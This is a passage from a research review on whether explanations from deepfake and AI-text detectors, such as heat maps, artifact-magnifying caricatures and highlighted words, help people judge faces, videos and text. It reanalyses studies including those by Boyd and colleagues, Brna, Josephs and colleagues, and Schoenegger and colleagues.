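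The help came from one of two kinds of detector, which makes six groups of 210 people. One kind had ordinary training, and the other, called "human-guided", was also trained to focus on regions that people had marked as important in earlier experiments. Both did poorly on these faces. The ordinary detector was right about 50% of the time and the human-guided one about 60%, and Boyd and colleagues did not tell participants this.

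People classified about 56% of the faces correctly without help. With a heat map they still scored about 56%, whether or not they also saw the detector's verdict. With the verdict alone they scored 59%, or 61% when it came from the human-guided detector. These scores are all poor, because two thirds of the faces were synthetic and answering "synthetic" every time would have scored 67%.

It isn't surprising that the map alone didn't help, since red over the eyes shows that the eyes affected the detector's output but not whether they made the face look real or fake. But adding a map to the verdict also seems to have cancelled the verdict's benefit. Boyd and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement over the same people's unaided scores with the verdict alone (*p* = 0.011), but not with the map alone (*p* = 0.315) or the two together (*p* = 0.369). They report no direct test of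 the verdict alone against the verdict with a map. Individual scores elsewhere in the paper have a standard deviation of roughly 16 points, and if the averages pool both detectors, about 420 people received each kind of help. The standard error of the difference would then be about one point, so a three-point loss is probably not due to chance.

### More agreement, less accuracy

People generally agreed with the detector more when a map accompanied its verdict, even though they were less accurate. Boyd and colleagues suggest that seeing the detector's reasons made people more confident in its decisions, and that their accuracy fell because the detector was so often wrong.

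Under the agreement model, more agreement can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. With detectors that are right 50% or 60% of the time, more agreement alone would leave people's accuracy unchanged or raise it slightly. For accuracy to fall by three points while agreement rises, the gap between how often people agree with right verdicts and how often they agree with wrong ones has to shrink by at least six points. So if the drop is real, the maps made people worse at telling which verdicts to accept, which is a more serious problem than making them agree more often.

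It is unclear why a map would do this. Boyd and colleagues laid the colours directly over the face, in an animation that cycled through the maps of ten separately trained models in ten seconds. The animation can't have hidden much of the detail that people needed, because participants who saw it without a verdict did about as well as they had done unaided. A mismatch between the maps and the regions that people find relevant doesn't fully explain the result either. The human-guided detector's maps were closer to the regions that participants marked themselves (a mean squared error of about 0.13, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary detector), but they also didn't raise accuracy.

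The paper's agreement figures are not reliable enough to support the claim that people agreed more with the better detector. In the text, Boyd and colleagues report 60% agreement with the human-guided detector and 50% with the ordinary one, and infer that people recognised the better detector and trusted it more. But a table in the same paper gives 55.8% for the human-guided detector and 57.3% for the ordinary one. The text and table could both be correct, because the table covers only a subset of the images and the difference between its two figures could easily be due to chance. However, 60% and 50% are also the two detectors' accuracies, so the text may have reported accuracy as agreement by mistake. The table also seems to contain an error. Each person saw six authentic and twelve synthetic faces, so overall accuracy should be one third of the way from the synthetic score to the authentic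 score. This holds for the follow-up experiments, but the figures for the two original detectors are off by more than a percentage point.

### Six generators of very unequal difficulty

Unaided participants recognised about 66% of the authentic faces and 52% of the synthetic ones. The 52% is an average across six generators, and the results varied widely between them. All six are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces pictures while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Participants recognised 94% of the faces from ProGAN, the oldest, and 90% of those from StarGANv2, which makes new identities by transferring the style of one face to another. In the StyleGAN family, they recognised 40% of the faces from the original, 36% from StyleGAN3, 26% from StyleGAN2-ADA (a variant for small training sets) and 25% from StyleGAN2.

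At 25%, people did much worse than guessing on StyleGAN2's faces. They took about three quarters of them for authentic, but only about two thirds of the authentic faces, so whatever signs they used must have misled them. StyleGAN2's developers had removed irregular artifacts found in the original StyleGAN's pictures, and the drop from 40% to 25% is consistent with people having relied on those artifacts. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), which reviews nine studies of how well people recognise deepfake faces, concludes that untrained people are often near chance on high-quality fakes. Boyd and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about such averages, because accuracy can also average near chance when some faces fool almost nobody and others fool most people.

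Almost everybody can already see what is wrong with a ProGAN face, so a map adds little. With StyleGAN2, people would have to trust the map over their own eyes, and it might highlight a patch of skin that looks normal to them. Boyd and colleagues suggest that the maps didn't help because people are generally good with faces and can spot unusual features without assistance. This is plausible for ProGAN and StarGANv2, but it doesn't fit the other four generators, where people missed most of the fakes.

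The averages for aided participants aren't broken down by generator, so we can't tell for which generators the verdict helped or the map did harm. People's use of a verdict seems to depend on the image. In *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI*, 292 participants in Britain judged disinformation images and then saw a detection tool's correct verdict. How much they relied on it to revise their answers depended on how realistic the image looked and how confident they already were. If maps work in a similar way, experiments with the same software could reach opposite results depending on whether most of the fakes were crude or convincing.

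### Changing the detector's accuracy

The other 300 participants took part in follow-up experiments, 50 in each of six conditions, and saw verdicts but no heat maps. Boyd and colleagues produced the verdicts themselves and presented them as an AI's, which let them fix the accuracy at 90% or 10%. People scored 63.2% and agreed with 62.8% of the verdicts when the verdicts were 90% accurate, compared with 56.6% and 47.6% when they were 10% accurate.

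In the remaining four conditions, a sentence above each face stated how often the AI was right. The detector was either the human-guided one, which was 60% accurate, or the artificial one, which was 90% accurate. The stated accuracy was true for half of the groups and false for the others. The best result in the experiment, 65.2%, came from people who had the 90%-accurate detector and were told its true accuracy.

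People agreed less with the bad detector than with the good one, and Boyd and colleagues conclude from this that people sense a detector's quality without being told. But people who are right more often than not would agree less with a bad detector just by giving their own answers, even if they sensed nothing about its quality.

The published averages are enough to separate the two effects. In the notation of the agreement model, where *p* is the detector's accuracy, overall agreement is *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*w*. Solving this together with the model's formula for human accuracy gives the rates of agreement with right verdicts (*r*) and with wrong ones (*w*):

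*r* = (accuracy + agreement − (1 − *p*)) / 2*p*

*w* = ½ + (agreement − accuracy) / 2(1 − *p*).

The last two columns of this table are calculated in this way from Boyd and colleagues' averages.

| Detector's accuracy | What participants were told | Human accuracy | Overall agreement | Agreement when right (*r*) | Agreement when wrong (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | nothing | 63.2% | 62.8% | 64% | 48% |
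| 10% | nothing | 56.6% | 47.6% | 71% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% | 59.6% | 55.7% | 63% | 45% |
| 60% | 90% | 60.8% | 59.6% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 60% | 62.4% | 62.4% | 64% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 67% | 51% |

In the first two rows, people were no less willing to accept verdicts from the worse detector. They accepted 45% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 48% for the better one, and if anything more of its right ones. Some of these figures are rough, because each person saw only about two wrong verdicts from the 90% detector and two right ones from the 10% detector. But if people always accepted 64% of right verdicts and 45% of wrong ones, whatever the detector, they would agree with the better detector 62% of the time and the worse one 47% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. So the drop in agreement is not evidence that anyone noticed the difference between the detectors,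 at least over 18 faces without feedback.

An explicit statement of the detector's accuracy may have had a small effect. People who believed that the 60% detector was 90% accurate accepted about four percentage points more of its correct verdicts and three points more of its wrong ones. This looks like a general increase in agreement, and it slightly improved their accuracy because the detector was still right more often than wrong. But the differences in accuracy between the four groups given a statement are too small to rely on. With 50 people in each group, even the 2.8-point difference between the true and false descriptions of the 90% detector could easily be chance.

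*Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025) also varied a deepfake detector's performance in an online experiment with 400 people. It reports that participants adjusted how much they depended on the detector according to the risk they perceived, which is different from noticing how often it was right.

The follow-ups clearly show how much accuracy people lose by not following a good detector. Participants who knew that the detector was 90% accurate scored 65%, but they would have scored 90% by copying it.

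### Sixty faces with a detector that was wrong half the time

*The Impact of Neural Network Visualizations on User Decision Making*, a master's thesis at Brno University of Technology (Brna, 2025), compared how separate groups of people judged faces with and without heat maps. Of the 204 participants whose answers Brna analysed, 70 had no aid, 67 saw the detector's score (a percentage for how likely the face was to be a deepfake) and 67 saw the score and a heat map made with Grad-CAM++. All the participants judged the same 60 faces, half of them fake, and rated their confidence each time.

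The faces came from FaceForensics++, a dataset of videos in which software has swapped or re-animated real people's faces. Brna trained two detectors, which were right over 92% of the time on ordinary test images from this dataset. For the experiment, Brna chose images so that the detectors would be wrong on half of them, to see what people do when a detector fails.

| Group | Accuracy, all images (mean) | Accuracy when the detector was right (median) | Accuracy when the detector was wrong (median) |
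|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 66.6% | about 72% | 60% |
| Score | 64.8% | about 78% | 52% |
| Score and heat map | 65.9% | about 78% | 57% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.294). The detector's score helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the images the detector got wrong, the group with only the score did significantly worse than the unaided group (*p* = 0.001), but the group with the heat map did not.

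This result is only weak evidence that heat maps reduce blind trust, though Brna considers it strong support and the key finding of the thesis. To show that the map helped, Brna needed the group with the map to do better than the group without it, and the difference between 57% and 52% was not significant (*p* = 0.170). Neither was the difference in overall agreement with the detector (61.1% with the map and 62.5% without, *p* = 0.279). Brna did find one significant advantage for the map. On the images that the detector got wrong, the group with the map scored higher on a measure that adds points for confident correct answers and subtracts them for confident mistakes (*p* = 0.048). But that result only narrowly passes the usual threshold, and it was one of a large number of tests, so it is weak evidence too.

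One advantage of the design is that the detector was right exactly half the time, so any change in accuracy must come from telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Accuracy was 64.8% without the map and 65.9% with it, a difference of 1.1 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1.3 to +3.5 points, so the map may have helped modestly or not at all. Neither group that used the detector did better than the people who had no detector.

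The same two equations as before suggest that people accepted about 77% of right verdicts with or without the map, and that the map might have reduced the share of wrong verdicts they accepted from about 48% to 45%. Ideally, an explanation would have this kind of effect, with people rejecting slightly more wrong verdicts without rejecting more right ones. But the difference would hardly matter with a good detector. If people kept these habits with a detector that was right 92% of the time, they would score about 75% with or without the map, because the detector would make so few mistakes.

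Brna's thesis collected about as many judgments per aided group as the Notre Dame experiment by Boyd and colleagues, around 4,000, but on far fewer faces. Each of Brna's aided groups had 67 people who each judged 60 faces with help, while Boyd and colleagues had 210 people per group who each judged 18. Boyd and colleagues used 3,780 different faces, whereas Brna's aided judgments all concerned the same 60, so a handful of unusually helpful or misleading maps could have produced the result. Brna's participants were also mostly men, about 90% of them were under 35, and more than half had a technical education. The thesis is a careful small experiment, but it leaves open whether heat maps help and shouldn't count as a success for them.

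Brna divided the detectors' scores into five bands, from 0–20% to 81–100%, and put three genuine and three fake faces from each detector into every band. A score above 80% was therefore no more likely to belong to a fake than a score below 20%. Participants agreed with 85% to 90% of the verdicts when the detector was both very sure and right, which suggests that they took the score seriously, as users of a real detector probably should. In this experiment, doing so could only hurt them on the half of the images that the detector got wrong. The advice sheet warned that the detector might be imperfect, but nobody would guess from that that its scores were unrelated to whether a face was fake.

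Participants who saw the map reported relying on the detector more than the other group did (*p* = 0.0499), but they agreed with it no more often. Their most common rating of the map's usefulness was "slightly", which would be accurate if the maps did little or nothing. Brna, who holds that the maps helped, treats the low rating as a paradox.

### A gain in accuracy without better reliance

The most favourable result for visual explanations comes from *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations*, a workshop paper at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction. In an online experiment on deepfake faces with a representative sample of 381 UK residents, the explanations significantly increased both accuracy and trust but did not improve appropriate reliance. Participants often followed the detector when it was wrong and rejected it when it was right.

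The published abstract reports only the direction of these effects, not their size, the detector's accuracy or the rates of agreement. With two possible answers, people who accept more of the detector's wrong verdicts and reject more of its right ones must become less accurate, however good the detector is. Since accuracy rose, the explanations can't have made both errors more frequent. More probably, both errors remained common, and people either agreed more often with a detector that was usually right or changed their answers in some other way that made them more accurate overall.

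The most likely reading, which fits everything in the abstract, is that people agreed more with a mostly accurate detector, but confirming it would require separate rates for right and wrong verdicts. How to interpret the gain also depends on what the researchers compared the explanations with. If the comparison group had no AI at all, much of the gain may have come from the verdict, as it did at Notre Dame. If that group saw the verdict alone, the explanations themselves must have changed something.

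### Can the detector's accuracy explain the conflict?

Increased agreement can explain part of the difference between the experiments. Suppose that in every experiment a map makes people ten points more likely to accept any verdict. With a detector that is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises by six points. With Boyd and colleagues' two detectors, which were right 55% of the time on average, it rises by one point, which even a large experiment might miss. With Brna's detector, it doesn't change. A map that only increases agreement could therefore look useful in the British experiment, if the detector there was reasonably good, and useless in the other two.

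But the model doesn't fit two other results well. People at Notre Dame seem to have scored three points lower with a map and a verdict than with the verdict alone, and more agreement with those detectors could not have lowered their scores. Brna's participants agreed slightly less often when they had a map, though the difference could be chance. So we can't safely assume that heat maps always make people more compliant, either. The studies also used different maps, fakes and instructions, and any of these may matter as much as the detector.

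The fakes differed in kind as well as in quality. Boyd and colleagues used faces generated from scratch, where the traces a detector picks up may be spread over the whole picture. Brna used real faces altered by software, which can leave a seam or a blur in one place. A heat map can show viewers where to look for such a flaw, so heat maps should be most likely to help with fakes like these. Brna's slightly better result fits this, but is far too uncertain to prove it.

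Boyd and colleagues' participants saw moving colours on top of the face they had to judge, while Brna's saw a still map next to an untouched copy, which let them check the highlighted region for themselves. Both experiments used maps from the class activation family, which show broad, soft patches. People might respond differently to the rectangles or scattered dots that some other methods produced in Poletti and colleagues' comparison. The abstract of *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations* mentions only "visual explanations", which could mean any of these.

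The instructions may have had an effect too. In Boyd and colleagues' experiment at Notre Dame, participants had to mark their own evidence on every face, with or without help. This could have made them look more carefully and left less for a map to add. They received no warning about errors, whereas Brna's participants did. Brna also gave a percentage, where Boyd and colleagues gave only "Synthetic (Fake)" or "Authentic (Real)", and a score of 55% is a reason for doubt even without a map. In both experiments the help appeared together with the face, so the agreement rates include people who would have given the same answer without it.

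A simple experiment could show how much of the conflict is due to the detector. It would show people the same faces with and without a heat map, once with verdicts that are 60% accurate and once with 90%, and report separately how often they agreed with right and wrong verdicts. Boyd and colleagues came close to this design, but they dropped the heat maps before varying the accuracy because the verdict alone had worked best. In November 2026, Hashmi and colleagues still wrote that controlled experiments needed to establish the value of detector outputs and explanatory evidence. They asked that these experiments measure appropriate reliance, response bias and performance on unfamiliar material as well as accuracy.

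## Does exaggerating artifacts work better than pointing at them?

A heat map marks a region, but viewers still have to find the flaw in it. *Deepfake Caricatures* (Fosco, Josephs and colleagues, 2022) describes software developed at MIT to make the flaw itself easier to see. It magnifies unnatural movements in a video until the face visibly ripples, much as a caricature exaggerates a face's most distinctive features.

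### How the software makes a caricature

The system, CariNet, first predicts where people would notice something wrong. To train it, Fosco and colleagues showed three-second deepfake clips to about eleven people per video, who painted over whatever looked unnatural. The researchers combined the roughly 20,000 annotations on 1,800 videos into heat maps and trained the network to reproduce them. The network's maps had a correlation of 0.75 with the human ones, compared with 0.42 for a plain blob in the middle of the frame.

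The software then magnifies movement in the places the map highlights. Write *e*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ₊₁ for the network's encodings of two consecutive frames, *A* for the heat map, and α for a strength that the operator chooses. Slightly simplified, the new frame is

*ê*ᵢ₊₁ = *e*ᵢ + α · *A* · (*e*ᵢ₊₁ − *e*ᵢ).

The term in brackets is the change between the two frames. (The paper's main equation swaps the two terms, which would reverse the movement, but its description of the network has them in this order.) Where α · *A* is 1, the face moves as it did in the original. Where it is 5, a one-pixel movement of the jaw becomes a movement of roughly five pixels. Where the map is close to zero, the software enlarges nothing, so a genuine face stays as it was only if its map is nearly blank. Fosco (2023), in a master's thesis on the method, says that it leaves real videos "virtually untouched".

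A ripple is only partly a faithful explanation. CariNet's classifier, which decides whether the video is fake, also uses the map, but it works nearly as well without it. When Fosco and colleagues removed the map from a smaller version of CariNet, its average AUC over four datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.84, where AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random real video. So the ripple shows where a person would probably notice a flaw, but that flaw may not have decided the verdict.

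### Viewers notice the ripples

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024) ran the main test of caricatures in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes*. Their first study used silent 12-second clips of single faces. The researchers removed the crudest deepfakes and any they could not tell from the real video. Participants judged each clip as real or fake and learned after every answer whether they were right. All groups saw real clips, mixed with ordinary deepfakes for some groups and with caricatures of the same deepfakes for others. Each group had 180 people.

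| Viewing condition | Fakes detected, ordinary | Fakes detected, caricature | Real clips called fake, ordinary | Real clips called fake, caricature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (half the clips fake) | 73.3% | 95.1% | 28% | 3% |
| Only 20% of clips fake | 54.8% | 94.9% | 16% | 2% |
| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 94.4% | 28% | 4% |
| Counting digits at the same time | 67.4% | 92.6% | 31% | 8% |
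| Blurred, compressed video | 65.5% | 93.2% | 40% | 6% |

Detection of ordinary deepfakes dropped most when fakes were rare. People could still tell real from fake about as well as before, but they were more reluctant to answer "fake". Caricatures were obvious enough to overcome that reluctance. In an earlier experiment by Fosco and colleagues, people detected caricatures 14 percentage points more often than ordinary deepfakes even after seeing a clip for only 0.3 seconds, and 43 points more often after five seconds.

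In the last two columns of the table, people called 28% of the real clips fake in one version and 3% in the other, even though both versions drew unaltered clips from the same set. With feedback after every answer, participants could quickly learn that fakes rippled and real faces did not, so they came to treat the absence of ripples as proof that a face was real.

That would be a dangerous lesson with a detector that misses some fakes. If viewers judged only 3% of the missed fakes to be fake, the same rate as for real clips, the detector would have to catch about 76% of all fakes for viewers to match the 73% they detected without help. If it caught fewer, caricatures would make people worse at detecting fakes.

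### More persuasive than a sentence

People might notice a ripple without believing it, so the second study compared caricatures with a text verdict. Its 298 participants each judged 60 videos, half of them fake, without feedback. They first moved a slider between "100% confident REAL" and "100% confident FAKE". Then they clicked to see the model's guess, which was either a sentence ("The model estimates that this video is FAKE") or the video itself, rippling if it was fake and unchanged if it was real. Finally, they went back to the original video and could move the slider again.

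Josephs and colleagues sorted the fakes by how often people had detected them in the first study. On easy fakes, the two formats led to similar confidence and accuracy. On medium and hard ones, people who saw caricatures ended up more confident and accurate (*p* = 0.030 and *p* = 0.010 for the interactions with difficulty). Caricatures also led people to change their answers more often at every level of difficulty (*p* < 0.001), though when people moved the slider, they moved it about as far in both groups.

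Even so, people who saw caricatures correctly identified only 64.4% of the fakes. The detector was always right, and the instructions explained that it distorted videos it rated as probably fake, yet people still answered "real" more than a third of the time after watching a fake face ripple. In an earlier comparison with 30 people per condition, Fosco and colleagues found that viewers detected 53% of fakes unaided, 78% with a text label and 94% with a caricature. Participants in the later study may have detected fewer with caricatures because they had already committed to an answer, and saw the undistorted face again before giving their final one.

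People who were more confident at the start were less likely to revise their answers in response to the detector (a partial correlation of −0.39). Their initial accuracy was almost uncorrelated with whether they revised (0.012).

### A detector that was never wrong

None of the participants in either study saw a wrong verdict. In the first, the researchers distorted every fake in the caricature groups and no real clip. In the second, they presented the known answers as the model's verdicts and analysed only the fake videos. In the agreement model's terms, they measured agreement with right verdicts (*r*) but could not measure agreement with wrong ones (*w*). The results show that caricatures persuade people, but not whether people would trust caricatures less when the detector deserves less trust.

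Josephs and colleagues used a detector that made no errors for two reasons. People cooperate less with a model after they have seen it make mistakes, so errors would have made it harder to isolate the effect of the format. A perfect detector also shows the most that any format could achieve. This design is reasonable for comparing two kinds of warning, but deciding whether to put either on a video platform would require an experiment with a detector that makes errors.

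One argument for exaggerating artifacts is that people often ignore text. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022), participants who saw a model's prediction switched their answer between real and fake only 12% of the time. In other work, heat maps did no better than text. Josephs and colleagues argue that people are exceptionally sensitive to distorted faces, and that a caricature amplifies the cues viewers already use unaided. Text is also easy to miss among the captions, icons and logos that surround online videos. A warning that is hard to ignore is valuable if the main problem is that people rely too little on good detectors.

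Another argument for caricatures is that the method "grants humans the ability to make their own judgment", according to MIT CSAIL's *Deepfake Caricatures* project page. This is harder to accept, because the viewer is judging a video that the detector has already altered. Josephs and colleagues even suggest adding distortions to fakes that other software has identified from metadata, the information stored with a file. Those distortions would look like evidence about the face but would only label the video as fake.

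### What happens when fakes are rare

Suppose a platform runs a caricature system on 10,000 videos, of which 1% are fake. The system distorts 95% of the fakes and 10% of the real videos. That gives 95 distorted fakes and 990 distorted real videos, so only about 9% of the 1,085 distorted videos are fake. For even half of them to be fake, the system would have to distort fewer than 1% of the real videos.

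A 10% false-positive rate is optimistic for CariNet, which had an AUC of 76.9% on the dataset that supplied the clips for the user studies. If its scores for real and fake videos follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 95% of the fakes would also flag about 73% of the real videos. Only about 1.3% of the flagged videos would then be fake, which is hardly better than picking videos at random. Newer detectors may do much better, and the distortion step doesn't depend on this classifier.

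Any warning, including a text label, has this problem when fakes are rare, but the format affects how many of the 990 false alarms people accept. If viewers accept half, roughly the rate at which people accepted wrong text verdicts in the follow-up experiments by Boyd and colleagues, they wrongly dismiss 495 genuine videos. If they accept 95%, the rate at which participants in the first caricature study answered "fake" to a rippling face, they dismiss about 940.

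Unaided viewers also mistake real videos for fakes. In the condition with 20% fakes, participants without caricatures called 16% of the real clips fake, which would be 1,584 of the 9,900 real videos here. The example's system could therefore still be an improvement for people who are actively looking for fakes. But most people scrolling through a feed aren't looking for them and probably suspect far fewer videos, so for them nearly all of the 940 would be new mistakes.

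### When a genuine face ripples

A viewer can catch a wrong label by comparing it with the face, because the label leaves the video intact. A wrong caricature is harder to catch because it changes the face. Unless the platform also offers the original, the viewer has nothing to check a ripple it adds against, and the ripple looks like the kind of flaw a careful viewer would search for. She also cannot easily tell an enlarged artifact from an enlarged twitch, since genuine faces contain plenty of small movements. *How Do Deepfakes Move?* (Demir and Çiftçi, 2024) magnifies the motion in both real and fake faces to help software tell them apart.

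Distortion may also damage a person's credibility when nobody suspects a fake. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 333 people a genuine educational video, either untouched or with a faint second copy of the picture drifting ahead of and behind it. People found the message less credible with the distortion, even though the researchers had chosen an effect unlikely to suggest deception. The experiment did not include a detector, and the distortion covered the whole picture rather than just the face.

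Video calls provide similar evidence. *Video-call glitches trigger uncanniness and harm consequential life outcomes* (Brucks, Rifkin and Johnson, 2025) found that small glitches, including ones that distort faces, feel eerie and make people judge the person on the screen more harshly. In an experiment with 497 people, 77% felt confident about working with a health professional after a smooth call, but only 61% did after a glitchy one, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). The glitches lowered confidence even though most people know that a bad connection is unrelated to a doctor's competence. Similarly, a rippling face might sway viewers even if they know that detectors make mistakes.

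Nobody seems to have tested how caricatures affect people when a detector wrongly flags a real video. The MIT project page has a clip labelled "Caricature on Real", but neither user study showed participants a distorted genuine face. The closest evidence comes from Groh and colleagues, who found that incorrect model predictions often made people less accurate, though those predictions didn't change the video.

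Caricatures might also make false alarms easier to recognise. The strength of the distortion depends on the heat map, so a genuine face with a faint map might ripple only slightly, while a fake would ripple strongly. Viewers could then learn to doubt weak ripples, which they can't do with a label that always reads "FAKE". The second study also shows that people can dismiss a ripple, since they did so with more than a third of the fakes.

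Josephs and colleagues took the danger seriously in a preprint of the same work, *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (2023). They asked whether more convincing warnings might make people trust an inaccurate model too much, whether people might turn against such a model more sharply once they noticed its errors, and whether somebody could use the warnings to discredit real videos. They left all three questions open, and the published article omits them. The article still warns that people who get used to rippling fakes may become less sensitive to the subtle artifacts in unmarked fakes, even if the detector never makes a mistake.

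## Do highlighted words help people judge suspected AI text?

Highlighted words give a reader little to check. Machine-written text usually stands out by how often certain words and constructions occur, and a reader can't judge that from a single word. If a detector shades "consequently" in an essay, the teacher sees a word that is spelled correctly, fits the sentence and appears in many essays that students wrote themselves. With an image, a viewer who sees red over an ear can at least examine the ear.

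The same words can count as evidence of either AI or human authorship. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, discuss an AI-generated post whose supposed author is "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. An explanation might accurately describe the phrase as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests a machine, or as informal, emotional language, which suggests a person.

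Some words that raise a detector's score are ordinary signs of education. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) examined 642 published abstracts and found that long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher "AI" scores outside the sciences. Highlighting those words might faithfully explain the score but still not help a teacher tell a good student's writing from a chatbot's. Detectors may also respond to quirks of the texts they were trained on. SHAP and LIME could reveal this, but according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), researchers have rarely used them this way.

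Some generated passages contain a contradiction that a reader can check. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) includes one about a file-sharing system with two servers, one of which turns out to be the client. But when Creo and Ranganath reviewed texts that their detector had misclassified, they often found no specific sign of who had written them.

### Colouring every word by how predictable it is

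One way around the problem is to show the frequencies themselves. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) runs each text through a language model, which guesses the next word at every position, and colours the actual word by its rank among the guesses. Words in the top ten are green, those in the top hundred yellow, those in the top thousand red and the rest purple. Human writers used words from outside the top hundred about 2.4 times as often as the generators did. A page with only green and yellow words is therefore suspicious, though a single purple word means little.

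GLTR doesn't classify texts, so readers must judge them from the colours. In a test with 35 students from a language-processing class, accuracy rose from 54.2% without the colours to 72.3% with them. Three of every five texts were machine-written, so a student who called everything fake would have scored 60%. Greater suspicion could explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

The coloured texts always came second, after a short tutorial, so practice and instruction may also have helped. The conditions also suited the tool, because two of the three machine-written texts in each round came from GPT-2, a 2019 generator set to favour predictable words, and GLTR's colours came from a smaller version of the same model. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledged that their method relies on generators favouring predictable words.

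### Deceptive hotel reviews

Unlike GLTR, most highlighting tools mark the words that influenced a classifier's prediction, and they usually show the prediction too. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, ran an early test of this format on hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half invented by paid crowd workers. None of the reviews were AI-generated, but the task was similar to judging suspected AI text in that people could barely do it unaided.

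The classifier was right 87% of the time. It highlighted the ten words with the largest weights, using darker blue for larger weights. Each version of the task had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews.

| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
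| Verdict and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighting words without showing the classifier's verdict improved accuracy only slightly. Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain came from the practice reviews, one of which was deceptive and had many highlighted instances of "my". One participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards. The highlights were of some use to people who had learned what a highlighted word indicated, but readers of a suspect essay seldom know this.

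Adding highlights to the verdict raised accuracy by almost 11 points, mostly because participants agreed more often with a classifier that was usually right. Participants with highlights agreed with 78.7% of the verdicts. The equations applied earlier to Boyd and colleagues' experiments give acceptance rates of about 79% for right verdicts and 74% for wrong ones. If participants had accepted 78.7% of right and wrong verdicts alike, they would still have scored about 71.2%, only 1.3 points below their actual 72.5%. A better ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones can therefore explain little more than one of the 11 points.

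Stating the classifier's accuracy worked about as well as the highlights, as one would expect if the highlights mainly made people more willing to agree. Highlighting random words also increased agreement, to 73.4%, but the real highlights had a significantly larger effect, so people weren't responding only to colour. Participants didn't respond very sensibly to the accuracy statement either, agreeing more often with a classifier described as 50% accurate than with one whose accuracy they didn't know. Adding that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times" largely removed this effect.

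### Predicting what a detector will do

Highlights might still teach people how a detector behaves. The Vienna study by Schoenegger and colleagues tested this with three detectors on answers to questions, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. One detector, trained on ChatGPT's answers, was 99% accurate on these texts. An older one, trained on GPT-2's output, was 92% accurate. The third, a cut-down version of DetectGPT, which needs no training on labelled examples, was 74% accurate.

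The researchers combined each detector with LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which produces if-then rules. LIME showed only the ten most influential words, while SHAP shaded the whole text. The 36 participants were computer science students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, and 27 of them had never worked with explanation methods. Each participant saw one detector and one explanation method.

Participants predicted the detector's decisions on 18 texts, once before and once after seeing explanations of its decisions on 18 others. The researchers had matched the two sets so that the detector seemed to respond to similar features in both. The detector labeled half the texts "human" and half "machine", so guessing would have scored about 50%.

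| Method | Correct predictions before explanations | Correct predictions after | *p* | "I understand why" (1 to 5) | Top word from the right source | Agreement between repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | 0.006 | 3.60 | 0.546 | 0.136 |
| Anchor | 0.694 | 0.699 | 1.000 | 2.57 | 0.589 | 0.160 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.551 | 3.06 | 0.692 | 0.695 |
| Random highlights | – | – | – | – | 0.565 | −0.167 |

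Participants rated LIME highest on all three questions about usefulness, including whether the explanations would help them predict the detector's decisions. But after they saw LIME's explanations, their prediction accuracy fell from 0.741 to 0.644. With 12 people per method and 18 texts each, that is 21 fewer correct predictions out of 216. SHAP and Anchor did not significantly change accuracy.

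The last two columns suggest why LIME might mislead people. For the first of them, the researchers built hybrid documents from random human and ChatGPT sentences. If a detector calls such a document "machine", the word with the highest score should come from a ChatGPT sentence. LIME's top word came from the right source 54.6% of the time, no better than the 56.5% for random highlights, while SHAP managed 69.2%. (For Anchor, which doesn't rank words, the figure is the average share of a rule's words that came from the right source.)

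In the final column, 1 means that repeated runs on the same text produce identical explanations, and 0 means that they agree no more than by chance. LIME scores 0.136, so two teachers who ran it on the same essay could see quite different words highlighted. Anyone who used LIME's ten words to infer how the detector works would often be drawing conclusions from random variation.

But SHAP's advantage depends on the test. When Schoenegger and colleagues removed ten words from texts that the detectors had classified correctly, accuracy fell by 50% for SHAP's top words, 47% for LIME's and 51% for random words. Removal tests have their own problems, but this result doesn't support the idea that SHAP found the words that mattered most.

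The LIME result is also somewhat uncertain. No group repeated the task without explanations, so tiredness or second thoughts may have contributed, although the other two groups faced the same conditions and did not get worse. Predictions became less accurate with all three detectors, but none of the drops was significant by itself. The significance test also treats 216 predictions as independent when they came from only 12 people, so the *p*-value of 0.006 is probably too small.

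Participants also never had to say who wrote a text, so the experiment doesn't show whether LIME made them worse at recognising ChatGPT's prose. Schoenegger and colleagues still advise against showing these explanations to untrained users, which seems right for software that people may use to support an accusation of cheating.

### Rewriting a text in each author's style

Showing people an example for comparison may work better than highlighting words. In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025) gave 95 people short samples from two writers and asked which one wrote a "mystery post". All the writers were human. Participants answered once alone and once after seeing an AI's verdict, which was right in five of their ten trials.

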